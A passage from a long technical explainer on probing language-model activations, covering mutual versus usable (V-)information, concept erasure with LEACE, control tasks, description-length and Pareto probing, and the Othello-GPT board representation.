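Nikolaou and colleagues also tested 4-bit models and found no collisions, but they had rounded the weights. Rounding weights produces a slightly different network that still computes its activations at higher precision. Rounding the activations themselves can directly make two different activations identical.

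But a few collisions hardly change the mutual information. Suppose 1,713 separate pairs collide among 100,000 equally likely texts. Identifying a text takes 16.6 bits, and the collisions remove only about 0.03 of them from the activation. Even this loss affects a label only when the two texts in a pair have different labels. So rounding means the theorem isn't exactly true of real computers, but it remains a good approximation for ordinary texts.

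### What is left to discover

The theorem holds for untrained networks too. In a transformer with random weights, the last activation determines whether the final noun is plural and whether the number of letters in the text is prime. If the input determines a variable, the activation therefore nearly always does too. If the text only partly determines the variable, such as whether its author was sincere, the activation carries exactly as much information about it as the text does. Either way, mutual information can't distinguish a trained layer from an untrained one, or from the raw text.

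Mutual information also can't detect what a network has learned about the world. It puts no limit on how we process the input, so we could even look up the answer. The words "the capital of France" therefore already determine "Paris". By this measure, a network that has learned the fact has no more information about the answer than one that hasn't.

The lower bounds in the previous section are still correct, but for a label such as plurality we could have predicted that the information was there. The probe shows that a weighted sum is enough to extract it, and that about a thousand examples are enough to find the weights. SIPIT followed by a good grammar checker could label the same nouns from any layer of an untrained network, but this decoder would do most of the computation. A probe can reveal how easily a variable can be extracted. Pimentel and colleagues said that ease of extraction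 needed a formal definition, and usable information is one.

### Where information really can be missing

Brain recordings are noisy and coarse, so they don't determine what a person saw. When Kamitani and Tong decoded the angle of lines from brain scans, they discovered that the scans contained this information.

Noise can also remove information from an artificial network. In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) studied noise as a way to protect users' text. A trained decoder recovered 94% of GPT-2 prompts exactly from clean activations, and none after Bell added suitably scaled noise. Noisy activations may no longer determine the text, though the failure of one decoder doesn't show that all the information is gone.

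Parts of a network are another exception. In a model that generates text, an early token's vector depends only on the text up to that point, so by the data processing inequality it can't carry more information about a later word than that text does. A single neuron with a 16-bit output has at most 65,536 possible values, far too few to give every two-token text its own value. The neuron could encode whether a noun is plural, which takes only one bit, but it isn't guaranteed to, so a probe on it can discover that this information is present.

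The same is true of a deliberate bottleneck. A layer that passes on only one of 1,000 possible codes carries at most about 10 bits of information about the input, and the designer can't know in advance which distinctions those bits will preserve.

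## How is information defined relative to a decoder?

Usable information is the reduction in uncertainty that the best decoder in a stated family achieves. It can be far lower than mutual information. Suppose an activation determines whether a noun is plural, but no linear probe can beat the base rate. If half the nouns are plural, the activation has 1 bit of mutual information with the label but zero bits of linear usable information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) introduced usable information in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* as "predictive V-information", where V is the decoder family.

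### The definition

Each decoder in V takes an activation and returns a probability for every possible value of Y. It must also return probabilities when it receives no activation, which Xu and colleagues write as ∅. The family of linear probes has one member for each choice of the weights w and the constant c.

The conditional V-entropy is the lowest cross-entropy that any decoder in the family can reach:

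H_V(Y|A) = inf E[−log₂ q(Y|A)], over all q in V

Here "inf" means the minimum, or the value that the cross-entropies approach if no decoder quite reaches it. H_V(Y) is the lowest cross-entropy without an activation, and the usable information is the difference:

I_V(A→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|A)

The lower bound on mutual information, H(Y) minus cross-entropy, uses the score of one trained probe. Usable information instead uses the best score that any probe in the family can achieve, so it doesn't depend on how well a particular probe was trained.

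The family must also satisfy a condition called optional ignorance. If any decoder in the family returns a distribution P for some input, the family must contain a decoder that returns P for every activation and for ∅. *Conditional Probing and Usable Information* explains that a linear probe can ignore an activation by setting its weights to zero.

Optional ignorance requires that any prediction available without the activation is also available with it. This guarantees that usable information is never negative, and that it is zero when A and Y are independent. Without this condition, we could require a probe's weight on a one-coordinate activation to be exactly 1 or −1. If the activation were a coin flip unrelated to a balanced label, the best such probe would have a cross-entropy of 1.17 bits, against 1 bit for a 50/50 prediction, so the usable information would be −0.17 bits.

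Logistic regression with a constant term can always predict the base rates, so for this family H_V(Y) equals H(Y). Usable information then can't exceed mutual information, since no decoder has a cross-entropy below H(Y|A). Adding decoders to such a family can't lower the usable information.

### Two special cases

If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information, because the family then includes the true posterior, whose cross-entropy is H(Y|A).

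Linear regression gives another familiar quantity. Let Y be a number, and let each decoder predict a normal distribution whose mean is a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates plus a constant. Fix the variance at 1/2. In nats, units based on the natural logarithm (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), the surprise is

−ln q(y|a) = (y − predicted mean)² + ½ ln π

Without the activation, the best prediction is the average of Y, and the mean squared error is Var(Y). With it, the mean squared error is whatever an ordinary linear regression leaves unexplained. The constant ½ ln π cancels, so

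I_V(A→Y) = R² × Var(Y)

where R² is the fraction of the variance that the regression explains.

These decoders have a fixed variance, so they usually can't match the true distribution of Y, and their usable information can exceed the mutual information. Suppose a linear decoder predicts a balanced binary label perfectly. If we code the label as 0 and 1, its variance is 0.25 and the usable information is 0.25 nats, or 0.36 bits. If we code it as 0 and 100, the usable information is 2,500 nats, although the mutual information is still 1 bit. Results from this family are therefore comparable only for variables measured in the same units.

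### The toy activation solved

The toy activation A = (a, b) records two independent coin flips, each +1 or −1. A linear probe can decode a using z = 5a, which gives the true value a probability of 0.993 and has a cross-entropy of about 0.01 bits. Larger weights push the cross-entropy as close to zero as we like, so the linear usable information about a is 1 bit.

The linearly usable information about whether a equals b is zero. For any linear probe z = w₁a + w₂b + c, the two "yes" activations, (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), have an average z of c, and so do the two "no" activations. The surprise is a convex function of z, so replacing each z with its class average can't raise the cross-entropy. The probe then gives every activation the same probability, and its cross-entropy on a balanced label is at least 1 bit, so no linear probe can do better than ignoring the activation.

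Adding a third coordinate that contains the product a·b lets a linear probe read the answer directly, because the product is +1 when a equals b and −1 otherwise.

| Activation | Variable | Mutual information | Linear usable information |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a, b) | value of a | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| (a, b) | whether a equals b | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| (a, b, a·b) | whether a equals b | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The product adds no mutual information, because anyone who knows a and b can compute it. But computing it creates 1 bit of linear usable information. A neural network layer with two neurons can do the same, because the sum of max(0, a + b) and max(0, −a − b) is 2 when a equals b and 0 when it doesn't. A linear probe can therefore do better on a later layer than on an earlier one, even though the later layer can't have more mutual information with the label.

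A linear probe can score above chance even when linear usable information is zero. On the original activation, a probe that computes z = a + b − 1 and guesses "yes" whenever z is positive gets three of the four cases right. Its cross-entropy is still 1.44 bits, because it gives the correct answer for (−1, −1) a probability of only about 0.05. A decoder that turned each guess into better probabilities could extract some information about whether a equals b, but turning z into a guess is non-linear, so that decoder is outside the linear family.

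### Encryption and one-way functions

Xu and colleagues illustrate the same idea with messages encrypted by RSA, a widely used encryption system. As with the encrypted images earlier, encryption doesn't change the mutual information between a message and a label such as its topic. But for a family of ordinary text classifiers, the encrypted text has almost no usable information about the topic, while the plain text may have a lot, so decryption creates usable information. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, point out that this also explains why learned representations are useful, since they can contain more usable information about a label than the raw input does.

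Unlike mutual information, usable information can differ between the two directions. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. For a decoder family limited to efficient algorithms, the primes would then have far more usable information about the product than the product has about the primes.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, observed such an asymmetry in trained transformers. They used Rule 30, which repeatedly updates each cell in a row of binary cells using its value and those of its two neighbours. Researchers believe it is hard to run backwards. Given the starting row, a transformer predicted the row eight updates later with the lowest possible cross-entropy. When it had to predict the starting row from that later row, its cross-entropy stayed above the minimum.

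Limiting the decoder can also reveal structure that mutual information does not capture. Xu and colleagues examined videos of handwritten digits that moved according to deterministic rules. By their account, every pair of frames has the same mutual information, so it cannot be used to determine the frames' order. When the decoder family was an image-generating network, frames closer together had more usable information about each other, although the trend was irregular. This was enough to recover the order of frames less than nine steps apart.

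### Estimating usable information

Nobody can search a whole family over the true distribution, so the usable information has to be estimated from N examples. Xu and colleagues' Theorem 1 limits the error when we fit the best decoder to those examples and compute the usable information from the same examples. With probability at least 1 − 2δ,

|true value − estimate| ≤ 4R + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

The theorem assumes that the examples are independent draws from the distribution of interest and every log-probability a decoder can return lies between −B and B. R is the family's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well its log-probabilities can match random plus and minus signs on N examples. A family that can memorise random labels has a large R, so the theorem is consistent with the earlier warning about scores on training data.

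If we keep a binary probe's probabilities between 0.001 and 0.999, B is 6.9 nats. For 95% confidence, the last term alone is 1.7 bits with 1,000 examples, which guarantees nothing about a binary label because the label carries at most 1 bit. With 100,000 examples, the term is 0.17 bits. The guarantee also does not apply to linear probes with unlimited weights, because their log-probabilities have no bound. In the toy example, limiting the probabilities only reduces the linear usable information about a from 1 bit to 0.9986 bits.

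For linear regression decoders with bounded weights, Xu and colleagues derive an error bound that depends on the length of the activation vectors but not on their number of coordinates. Mutual information, which puts no limit on the decoder, has no comparable general guarantee.

Researchers estimate usable information from a trained probe's held-out score. Apart from sampling error, this estimate is too low whenever training has missed the best decoder in the family. Overfitting can lower the estimate further before it reduces accuracy much. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four language models for ten passes through a dataset and found that estimated usable information was lowest at the end, although test accuracy had fallen only slightly from its peak. The models had begun to assign lower probability to the correct labels before they started predicting wrong ones.

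Estimates can also come out slightly above or below zero when the true value is zero. In *Data Checklist* (2024), Zhang, Behzad and colleagues use a threshold of 0.01 bits. One of their tests used SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. The pairs contained an estimated 0.969 bits of usable information for T5, a language model from Google. The words shared by the two sentences contained an estimated 0.289 bits on their own, well above the threshold.

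### Usable information for a single example

Usable information is an average over examples, and Ethayarajh and colleagues define a score for each one, which they call pointwise V-information (PVI):

PVI(a→y) = log₂ q(y|a) − log₂ q(y|∅)

Here y is the true value, q(y|a) is its probability under the family's best decoder with the activation, and q(y|∅) is its probability under the best decoder without the activation. For a probe, q(y|∅) is usually how often y occurs. On a balanced binary label, a q(y|a) of 0.8 gives a PVI of 0.68 bits, and a q(y|a) of 0.1 gives −2.32 bits.

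The average PVI equals the usable information, so the average can't be negative, but the PVI of a single example can be, even when the probe guesses correctly. Suppose 95% of nouns in a dataset are singular and the probe gives a singular noun a 90% probability of being singular. The guess is right, but the PVI is −0.08 bits.

Ethayarajh and colleagues used PVI to look for wrong labels in CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. They fine-tuned BERT once with the sentences and once with empty text, then compared the probabilities the two versions gave each label. "Cynthia chewed", which the dataset labels ungrammatical, had a PVI of −3.5 bits. Some of the sentences with the lowest values were mislabelled, though a low value can also mean that the label is right and the model has not learned to predict it.

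A PVI also depends on the model and the dataset. For SNLI, the correlation between different models' values was above 0.80, but for CoLA it was only between 0.40 and 0.65. The review "That was great!" might have different values in a set of restaurant reviews and a set of film reviews, because the best decoder for each set could differ. The average PVI over a subset isn't the subset's own usable information, because a decoder trained only on the subset might do better.

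### Erasing what linear probes can read

Engineers sometimes deliberately reduce linear usable information to zero through concept erasure, which edits activations to remove a variable, such as a person's gender, while changing as little else as possible. Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that the linear usable information about a label is zero exactly when every class has the same average activation.

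For a label with two classes, we can prove this as follows.

- **If the averages are equal,** replace every activation with the average for its class. Because the surprise is convex in z, this can't raise a linear probe's cross-entropy. But all the activations are now identical, so the probe can't beat the base rate, and it couldn't have beaten the base rate before the replacement either.
- **If the averages differ,** start with a probe that ignores the activation and predicts the base rate. The gradient of its cross-entropy with respect to the weights is −p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀), where p is the frequency of class 1 and μ₁ and μ₀ are the class averages. This isn't zero, so a small change of the weights in the direction μ₁ − μ₀ gives a probe that beats the base rate.

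This also confirms the result for the toy activation, where the average is (0, 0) both when a equals b and when it doesn't.

LEACE makes the class averages equal with the smallest possible mean squared change to the activations. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, removes the differences between the class averages, and then undoes the rescaling. This removes one direction for a two-class label, and it removed 17 dimensions from BERT's activations for 18 parts of speech. An older method, which repeatedly trains a linear classifier and deletes the directions it uses, removed 360 dimensions, and linear classifiers still did better than the base rate afterward.

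Non-linear probes can often recover what LEACE has hidden. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) used LEACE to erase facial attributes from the outputs of four image models. It scored probes by AUROC, the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Linear probes scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser. On new faces they scored 0.538 to 0.554, because averages in a sample only approximate those in the population. Small neural networks scored 0.863 to 0.903 on the new faces.

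A dataset can have zero linear usable information as a whole but still have some in a part of it. If we keep only the toy activations with b = +1, then a equals b exactly when a is +1, so a linear probe can tell perfectly whether they are equal. He et al. found a much weaker effect in chest X-rays after erasing information about whether the patient had a chest tube. Over the whole collection, the averages for images with and without a tube were equal. But when the images were split by whether the patient had a collapsed lung, linear probes still detected the tube within the two groups, with AUROCs of 0.564 and 0.530.

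An eraser can hide a class from every possible decoder only if it makes the full distribution of activations the same for every class, which means reducing the mutual information between activations and class to zero. Training against one kind of decoder isn't enough. When Xu and colleagues tested features designed to hide a sensitive attribute from one family of neural networks, other families could usually extract more information about it.

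Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, search for a projection that makes the classes' whole distributions as similar as possible, but they describe non-linear erasure as largely an open problem. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train one network to edit an activation and another to rebuild the original from the edited activation and the erased variable. They prove that the edit removes the variable and keeps everything else if the rebuilding is perfect and the edited activation is independent of the variable, though training may not achieve either condition. The proof also assumes that the variable is independent of the rest of the activation's content.

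Belrose and colleagues conjecture that, unless we know in detail how the data arose, it is in general infeasible to erase a variable so that no non-linear decoder can recover it, while preserving other information. In the worst case, the activations could contain the variable in encrypted form.

### Does a better decoder change what the network knows?

One objection to usable information is that it depends on the observer. The choice of decoder family can even change which of two activations is more informative. Compare the toy activation (a, b) with a single number that records whether a equals b but is wrong one time in ten. If we allow every decoder, the toy activation has 1 bit of information about whether a equals b, and the noisy record has 0.53 bits. If we allow only linear probes, the toy activation has 0 bits and the noisy record still has 0.53.

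Hewitt argues that this dependence fits our intuitions about knowledge. He imagines three boxes that receive 3SAT problems. A 3SAT problem is a logical formula with many true-or-false variables, and solving it means finding values that make the whole formula true. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for all such problems.

The "gold" box prints a solution to each problem, if one exists, as a string of ones and zeros. The "unk" box prints the solution with the words "blep" and "fren" instead, and a coin flip at the factory determined which word stands for 1. The "id" box prints a unique number for each problem. With unlimited computing power, we could work out a solution from any of these outputs. A decoder that only substitutes one symbol for another can recover the solution from the gold and unk boxes, but not from the id box, because it would have to solve the problem itself.

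Hewitt concludes that "a system knows exactly what it makes easier to predict". He thinks neural networks often resemble the unk box, since their activations can contain the results of useful work in an unfamiliar code. To measure what a network has made easier to predict, we also need to know how easy the prediction was from the input. Hewitt and his coauthors developed a conditional version of usable information for such comparisons.

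If information is defined relative to a decoder, inventing a better decoder could seem to add information to a network that hasn't changed. Hewitt offers two replies. We could accept that how much information a network has depends on the people trying to extract it. Or we could say that the better decoder was always possible, so the information was always extractable and the earlier score was only a lower bound.

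The lower-bound reply works well if the family of decoders is fixed, because the usable information is then a fixed number and a better probe only improves our estimate of it. But if we keep enlarging the family, the bound can rise to the mutual information. By that standard, even the id box contains usable information about the solution, because a powerful enough decoder could identify the problem from its number and solve it. A claim about the usable information in a network therefore needs a limit on how much computation the decoder may do, and how to choose that limit is a separate question.

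### Learned decoders and epiplexity

*Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training* (Kleinman, Idnani and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "usable information" for a slightly different quantity, H(Y) minus the test cross-entropy of a small neural network trained as the decoder. This measures what one trained decoder extracted, whereas Xu and colleagues' definition refers to the best decoder in the family. Kleinman and colleagues chose a neural network because the later layers of the network they study are built from the same kinds of operation, so those layers should also be able to access information that the decoder can extract.

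One study trained networks on a task in which the input gives the proportions of red and green squares on a checkerboard and the colours of a left and a right target. The network must choose the target that matches the checkerboard's main colour. Since the targets swap colours at random, the correct direction alone doesn't reveal the main colour. After training, the last layer of a small network had 1 bit of usable information about the direction and almost none about the main colour. When the network was first trained to report the main colour, for 20 passes through the data, and then trained to report the direction, a substantial amount of colour information remained.

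Epiplexity, which Finzi and colleagues introduced in 2026, measures how much structure a learner with limited computing power can find in data. Among all programs P that can run within a time limit T, they choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits, P(X) is the probability it gives to the data X, and X is usually a whole dataset. The length of the chosen program is the epiplexity. The remaining surprise is the time-bounded entropy, which corresponds more closely to V-entropy.

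To illustrate the difference, Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict rows of cells after 48 updates. Rule 15 was easy to learn and produced little time-bounded entropy or epiplexity. Rule 30 produced a lot of time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity, because the models made no progress on it. The models kept improving on Rule 54 as they received more computing power, and its epiplexity was high. The area between the training loss curve and its final value gives a rough estimate of epiplexity.

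V-entropy restricts which decoders we may use but does not account for how hard it is to find one. Finzi and colleagues object that the best decoder in a family may therefore be impossible to train in practice. In their estimates, a single time limit covers both training the model and running it.

For example, suppose someone assigns a yes-or-no label to each of 1,000 words by flipping a coin. A decoder with a lookup table can recover every label, so each occurrence of a word carries about 1 bit of usable information for a decoder family that includes lookup tables. The table takes about 1,000 bits to store. If the dataset contains 10,000 word occurrences, storing a word's label takes 1 bit and saves about 10, so the best program includes the table. Given the words, the labels then have about 1,000 bits of epiplexity and almost no time-bounded entropy. If the dataset contains only 500 occurrences,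 the table takes more bits than it saves, and the labels have almost no epiplexity and about 500 bits of time-bounded entropy. The usable information is about 1 bit per occurrence in both cases.

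## Which decoder should one choose?

Researchers who disagree about how powerful a probe should be are estimating different quantities. Some restrict the probe, often to a linear one, so that a good score reflects the activation and not the probe's own computation. Others want the most accurate probe they can train, because the higher the score, the more information they can show the activation contains.

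Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, argue for restricting the decoder. They point out that if an activation keeps all the information in the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. Such a probe might label parts of speech well because it has itself learned the task and uses the activation only to identify the words.

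Pimentel and colleagues define probing as estimating mutual information. Under that definition, a probe that learns the task and an activation that encodes the answer are the same thing, so they call the distinction a false dichotomy. They would choose the best-scoring probe, however complex it is, because it gives the tightest lower bound on that information.

Both sides are right, because they are estimating different quantities. A restricted probe estimates the information usable by a stated family of probes, while an unrestricted probe estimates mutual information. In the toy activation, the usable information about whether a equals b is 0 bits for linear probes, and the mutual information is 1 bit.

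A language model's representations, though, usually have the same mutual information with the labels as the input text does, so comparisons between strong probes mostly reflect properties of the language rather than the model. When Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText's context-free word vectors, their probes recovered more information about part of speech from BERT in only five of eleven languages. For dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between two words, BERT's largest advantage was 0.55 bits, in English, where the labels have an entropy of 4.48 bits.

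A strong probe is the right choice when we doubt that the information is present, as with a brain scan or a single neuron. To show that a network has made a variable easy to read, we have to limit the probe or measure how much work it does. In 2019 and 2020, researchers proposed several ways to do this, and some are still in use.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang give the probe a second task that it can learn only by memorising. For each word in the vocabulary, they draw one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random, with common tags more likely, and assign it to every occurrence of that word. "Dog" might be labelled a verb everywhere, for example. They then train the same kind of probe on these labels. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

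They tested this on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, with about 40,000 training sentences.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe gained 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced its accuracy on the real task. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training, was then the most popular way to restrain probes, but it left the large probe's selectivity at 4.1.

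Restricting the probe lowers accuracy more on some tasks. On the harder task of finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, a probe with a hidden layer was 92.3% accurate, while a bilinear probe, which multiplies pairs of activations through a single matrix, was 89.0% accurate. The more accurate probe had a selectivity of −0.7, so it did slightly better on the random task than on the real one.

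Selectivity can also change how we compare layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe is more accurate on the first layer because words are easier to identify there.

High selectivity means that the real tags are easier to extract than arbitrary facts about words, for a given probe and amount of data. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), describes it as a sign that the activation "genuinely encodes" the property. But the activation also determines the random tag, because it identifies the word and the word determines the tag. A perfect probe would therefore get nearly every random tag right for words it had seen in training, so its selectivity would be close to zero.

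*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a probe that prompts the language model to produce the label. The probe got 74.48% of the random tags right, 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real ones. This gap, called selectivity, was the smallest in the comparison, although another test had ranked the probe best. The paper questions the assumption that success on random tags must come from the probe alone.

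Pimentel and colleagues object to penalising memorisation at all, since learning a language involves memorising many words. They also note that the best "probe" for the random task needs no trained parameters, because it can look up each word's tag in the training data and guess the most common tag for words that don't appear there.

The two sides interpret the same errors differently. Hewitt and Liang's non-linear probe often labelled singular names ending in -s, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. They suspect it combined separate signals for "plural" and "proper noun" into a distinction that the network didn't make. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the non-linear probe makes fewer errors overall, so it is less likely to mislead us about what the activation contains. Both could be true, because Hewitt and Liang want to know how the network organises the information,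 while Pimentel and colleagues want to know how much information the activation contains.

Zhu and Rudzicz argue that selectivity and Pimentel and colleagues' criterion, the gain over context-free word vectors, have nearly the same error when both use cross-entropy. They ranked more than 10,000 probe settings by each criterion and report that the rankings "highly agree". The rank correlations were only 0.09 to 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement. Zhu and Rudzicz consider this high because switching between accuracy and cross-entropy within one criterion gave correlations of only 0.06 to 0.18. But correlations this low are weak evidence that the two criteria would lead to the same choice of probe.

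A control task should match whatever the probe could exploit, which isn't always the word's identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control. On Qwen 2.5 7B their AUROC was higher by 0.263 on average, and on Llama 3.1 8B it was higher by 0.284.

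### Description length

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) account for the effort of learning the probe as well as its errors. In the earlier example, both people had the same activations and the trained probe. Suppose the receiver now has only the activations. The sender then has to transmit enough information for the receiver to recover all the labels, including whatever the receiver needs to reconstruct the probe.

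Their online code does this without sending any weights:

1. The sender transmits a small first block of labels uncompressed, at log₂ K bits each if there are K possible values.
2. Both people train identical probes on the labels sent so far.
3. The sender uses the probe's probabilities to compress the next block. This costs −log₂ q(y|a) bits for each label.
4. They retrain on everything sent so far, and repeat until no labels remain.

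For example, take 1,000 balanced yes-or-no labels in blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 600. The first block takes 100 bits to encode. If the probe's cross-entropy on the next three blocks is 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 bits per label, they take 50, 80 and 180 bits, which brings the total to 410. For a probe that learns more slowly, with cross-entropies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the total is 530 bits. Both probes end with the same cross-entropy, but the first learned the pattern from fewer examples.

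Using ELMo's first layer, Voita and Titov needed 96 kilobits to encode the real part-of-speech tags and 515 to encode Hewitt and Liang's random ones. Either set would take about 5,100 kilobits uncompressed. On ELMo's initial word vectors, a large probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones (96.3% against 93.7%), but the real tags still took fewer kilobits (173 against 302). Across ten probe designs on these vectors, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, but description length was always shorter for the real ones.

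Description length was also more stable than accuracy. With one random seed, accuracy was higher for ELMo's first layer than for its second (97.48% against 97.31%), but with another it was lower (97.38% against 97.48%). The gap between the two layers' description lengths stayed large.

Voita and Titov's second method, the variational code, counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and removes units that save fewer bits than they add. Each probe started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The probe for real tags on the first layer of the network being studied kept 55 and 35 units, while the probe for random tags kept 272 and 260. The two methods gave similar description lengths, although the first measures how many examples a probe needs and the second measures how large it has to be.

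The online code is easier to use because it needs only an ordinary probe. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still uses description length, updating its probe on batches of ten examples. But the result depends on dataset size. As with epiplexity, the extra bits from learning are counted only once, so with enough data the number of bits per label approaches the final probe's cross-entropy and no longer reflects differences in learning speed.

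### Accuracy against complexity

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) point out in *Pareto Probing* that the variational code depends on a prior over the probe's weights, and that one can always pick a prior to favour a particular probe. They recommend plotting accuracy against complexity for many probes. The probes that no other probe beats on both measures form the Pareto frontier. The area under this frontier summarises how well probes perform on an activation across the whole range of complexity.

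They measure a linear probe's complexity by the rank of its weight matrix or by the matrix's nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values and roughly measures its size. For any probe, they can also shuffle the training labels and count how many the probe memorises.

Accuracy and complexity need to be considered together. Maximising accuracy alone leads back to mutual information, and minimising complexity alone leads to one-hot vectors, which give every word its own coordinate and contain nothing about context. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, part-of-speech probes were more accurate on one-hot and fastText vectors than on BERT's at every level of complexity, as measured by the nuclear norm. In English, looking up each word's label in the training data was 86% accurate.

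The task was too easy to show what BERT had learned, so the paper turned to full dependency parsing, where the probe has to work out the grammatical structure of the whole sentence. In English, the area under the frontier was 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for one-hot vectors. BERT also led in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. In Marathi, fastText scored slightly higher than BERT (0.27 to 0.25), perhaps because the Marathi training data has only about 3,000 words.

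### Untrained networks

One can also keep the decoder the same and change the network. Running the probe on a randomly initialised network shows how much of the score depends on training, which can be surprisingly little. Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's word vectors through an untrained network that mixed in context at random, and a linear probe still got 96.3% of part-of-speech tags right, almost as many as on the trained layers.

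Voita and Titov found a clearer difference in description length. In their version of the comparison, the trained first layer reached 97.8% accuracy and the random one 95.7%, but encoding the labels took 192 kilobits with the trained layer and 294 with the random one. With ELMo's word vectors alone, it took 462. Both random networks kept the trained word vectors, so these comparisons measure only what training added in the layers above.

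Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning as State Transition*, add a theoretical argument that a small probe can't fit a hard task by itself. Their method, V-probing, trains a linear probe together with some special input tokens and a small adjustment to the model's word vectors. (The name is unrelated to V-information.) Suppose the labels of N training examples are independent coin flips, the rest of the model contains nothing about them, and the trainable parameters can store at most P bits. Then the expected training accuracy satisfies

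accuracy ≤ ½ + √((ln 2 / 2) × P/N)

The predictions can carry at most P bits of information about the labels, or P/N bits per label. By Fano's inequality, an accuracy above one half requires at least 1 − H₂(accuracy) bits per label, and a standard approximation to H₂ gives the formula.

The bound is hard to apply in practice. With 20,000 examples, it limits accuracy to below 60% only if P is at most 577 bits, which is about 36 weights of 16 bits each. For a yes-or-no question on Qwen2.5-7B, the linear probe alone has 7,168 weights, or about 115,000 bits, which puts the bound well over 100%. The argument works only if the probe's effective capacity is far smaller than the number of bits used to store its weights. The bound also applies to training accuracy, while Zhang and colleagues report test accuracy, which memorising coin flips wouldn't improve.

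Zhang and colleagues' comparison with an untrained model is better evidence. On the hardest yes-or-no logic puzzles, where guessing gives 50%, the probe scored 60.25% with the trained model and 52.20% with the untrained one. On the two easier versions of a deduction task with four possible answers, where guessing gives 25%, it scored 100% on both with the trained model, and 55.00% and 57.24% with the untrained one. Training made a large difference, but the task was partly solvable without it, contrary to Zhang and colleagues' statement that the untrained model stays close to guessing.

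### Why linear probes are the usual choice

Linear probes are convenient because fitting one is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in a poor local solution. Hewitt and Liang also found that linear probes were selective without careful tuning. A better reason to choose them is that a transformer's own components start by applying linear maps to activations. An attention head multiplies an activation by a matrix to produce what it copies to other positions. A multi-layer perceptron starts with weighted sums, and the final layer computes each token's score as a weighted sum. If a linear probe can extract a variable, these components could in principle extract it too.

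Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, turn this into a theorem. They consider a feature that several contexts share, such as being about France, and assume that one weighted sum of a linear map's outputs recovers it in every context. That sum is also a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, so a single vector of weights, w, recovers the feature in every context. The part of the activation that carries the feature to the map's output therefore always lies in the same subspace, which depends only on w.

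This explains why one probe can work across many contexts, but it assumes that the feature is linearly decodable. Saurez and colleagues' own experiment shows that the variables a network depends on need not be linearly decodable. They trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97 and replaced its final linear map with a multi-layer perceptron. The network reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. In some runs the network arranged the numbers in a circle, and then the linear probe succeeded as well.

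Ordinary transformers also contain components that read their input non-linearly. As in the toy example, a multi-layer perceptron can compute a variable that no linear probe could read from its input. Attention determines how much weight to give each position by multiplying a linear reading of one position by a linear reading of another. If we want to know what these components can access, a small non-linear probe may be a closer match than a linear one.

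### The Othello board

A linear probe can also fail because the researcher chose the wrong variable. In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes Othello-GPT, a small transformer that learned to produce legal moves from lists of earlier moves. The researchers trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, but non-linear ones had an error of only 1.7%, compared with 26.2% on an untrained network, according to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025). The network seemed to store the board in a non-linear form.

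*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) instead labelled each disc "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player whose turn it was. Linear probes decoded these labels with high accuracy by the fourth layer. In a similar experiment in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), accuracy rose from 90.8% in the first layer to 99.5% in the last. That paper explains that the new labels suit the network because the rules for a legal move depend on which discs are yours and which are your opponent's, and are the same for both colours.

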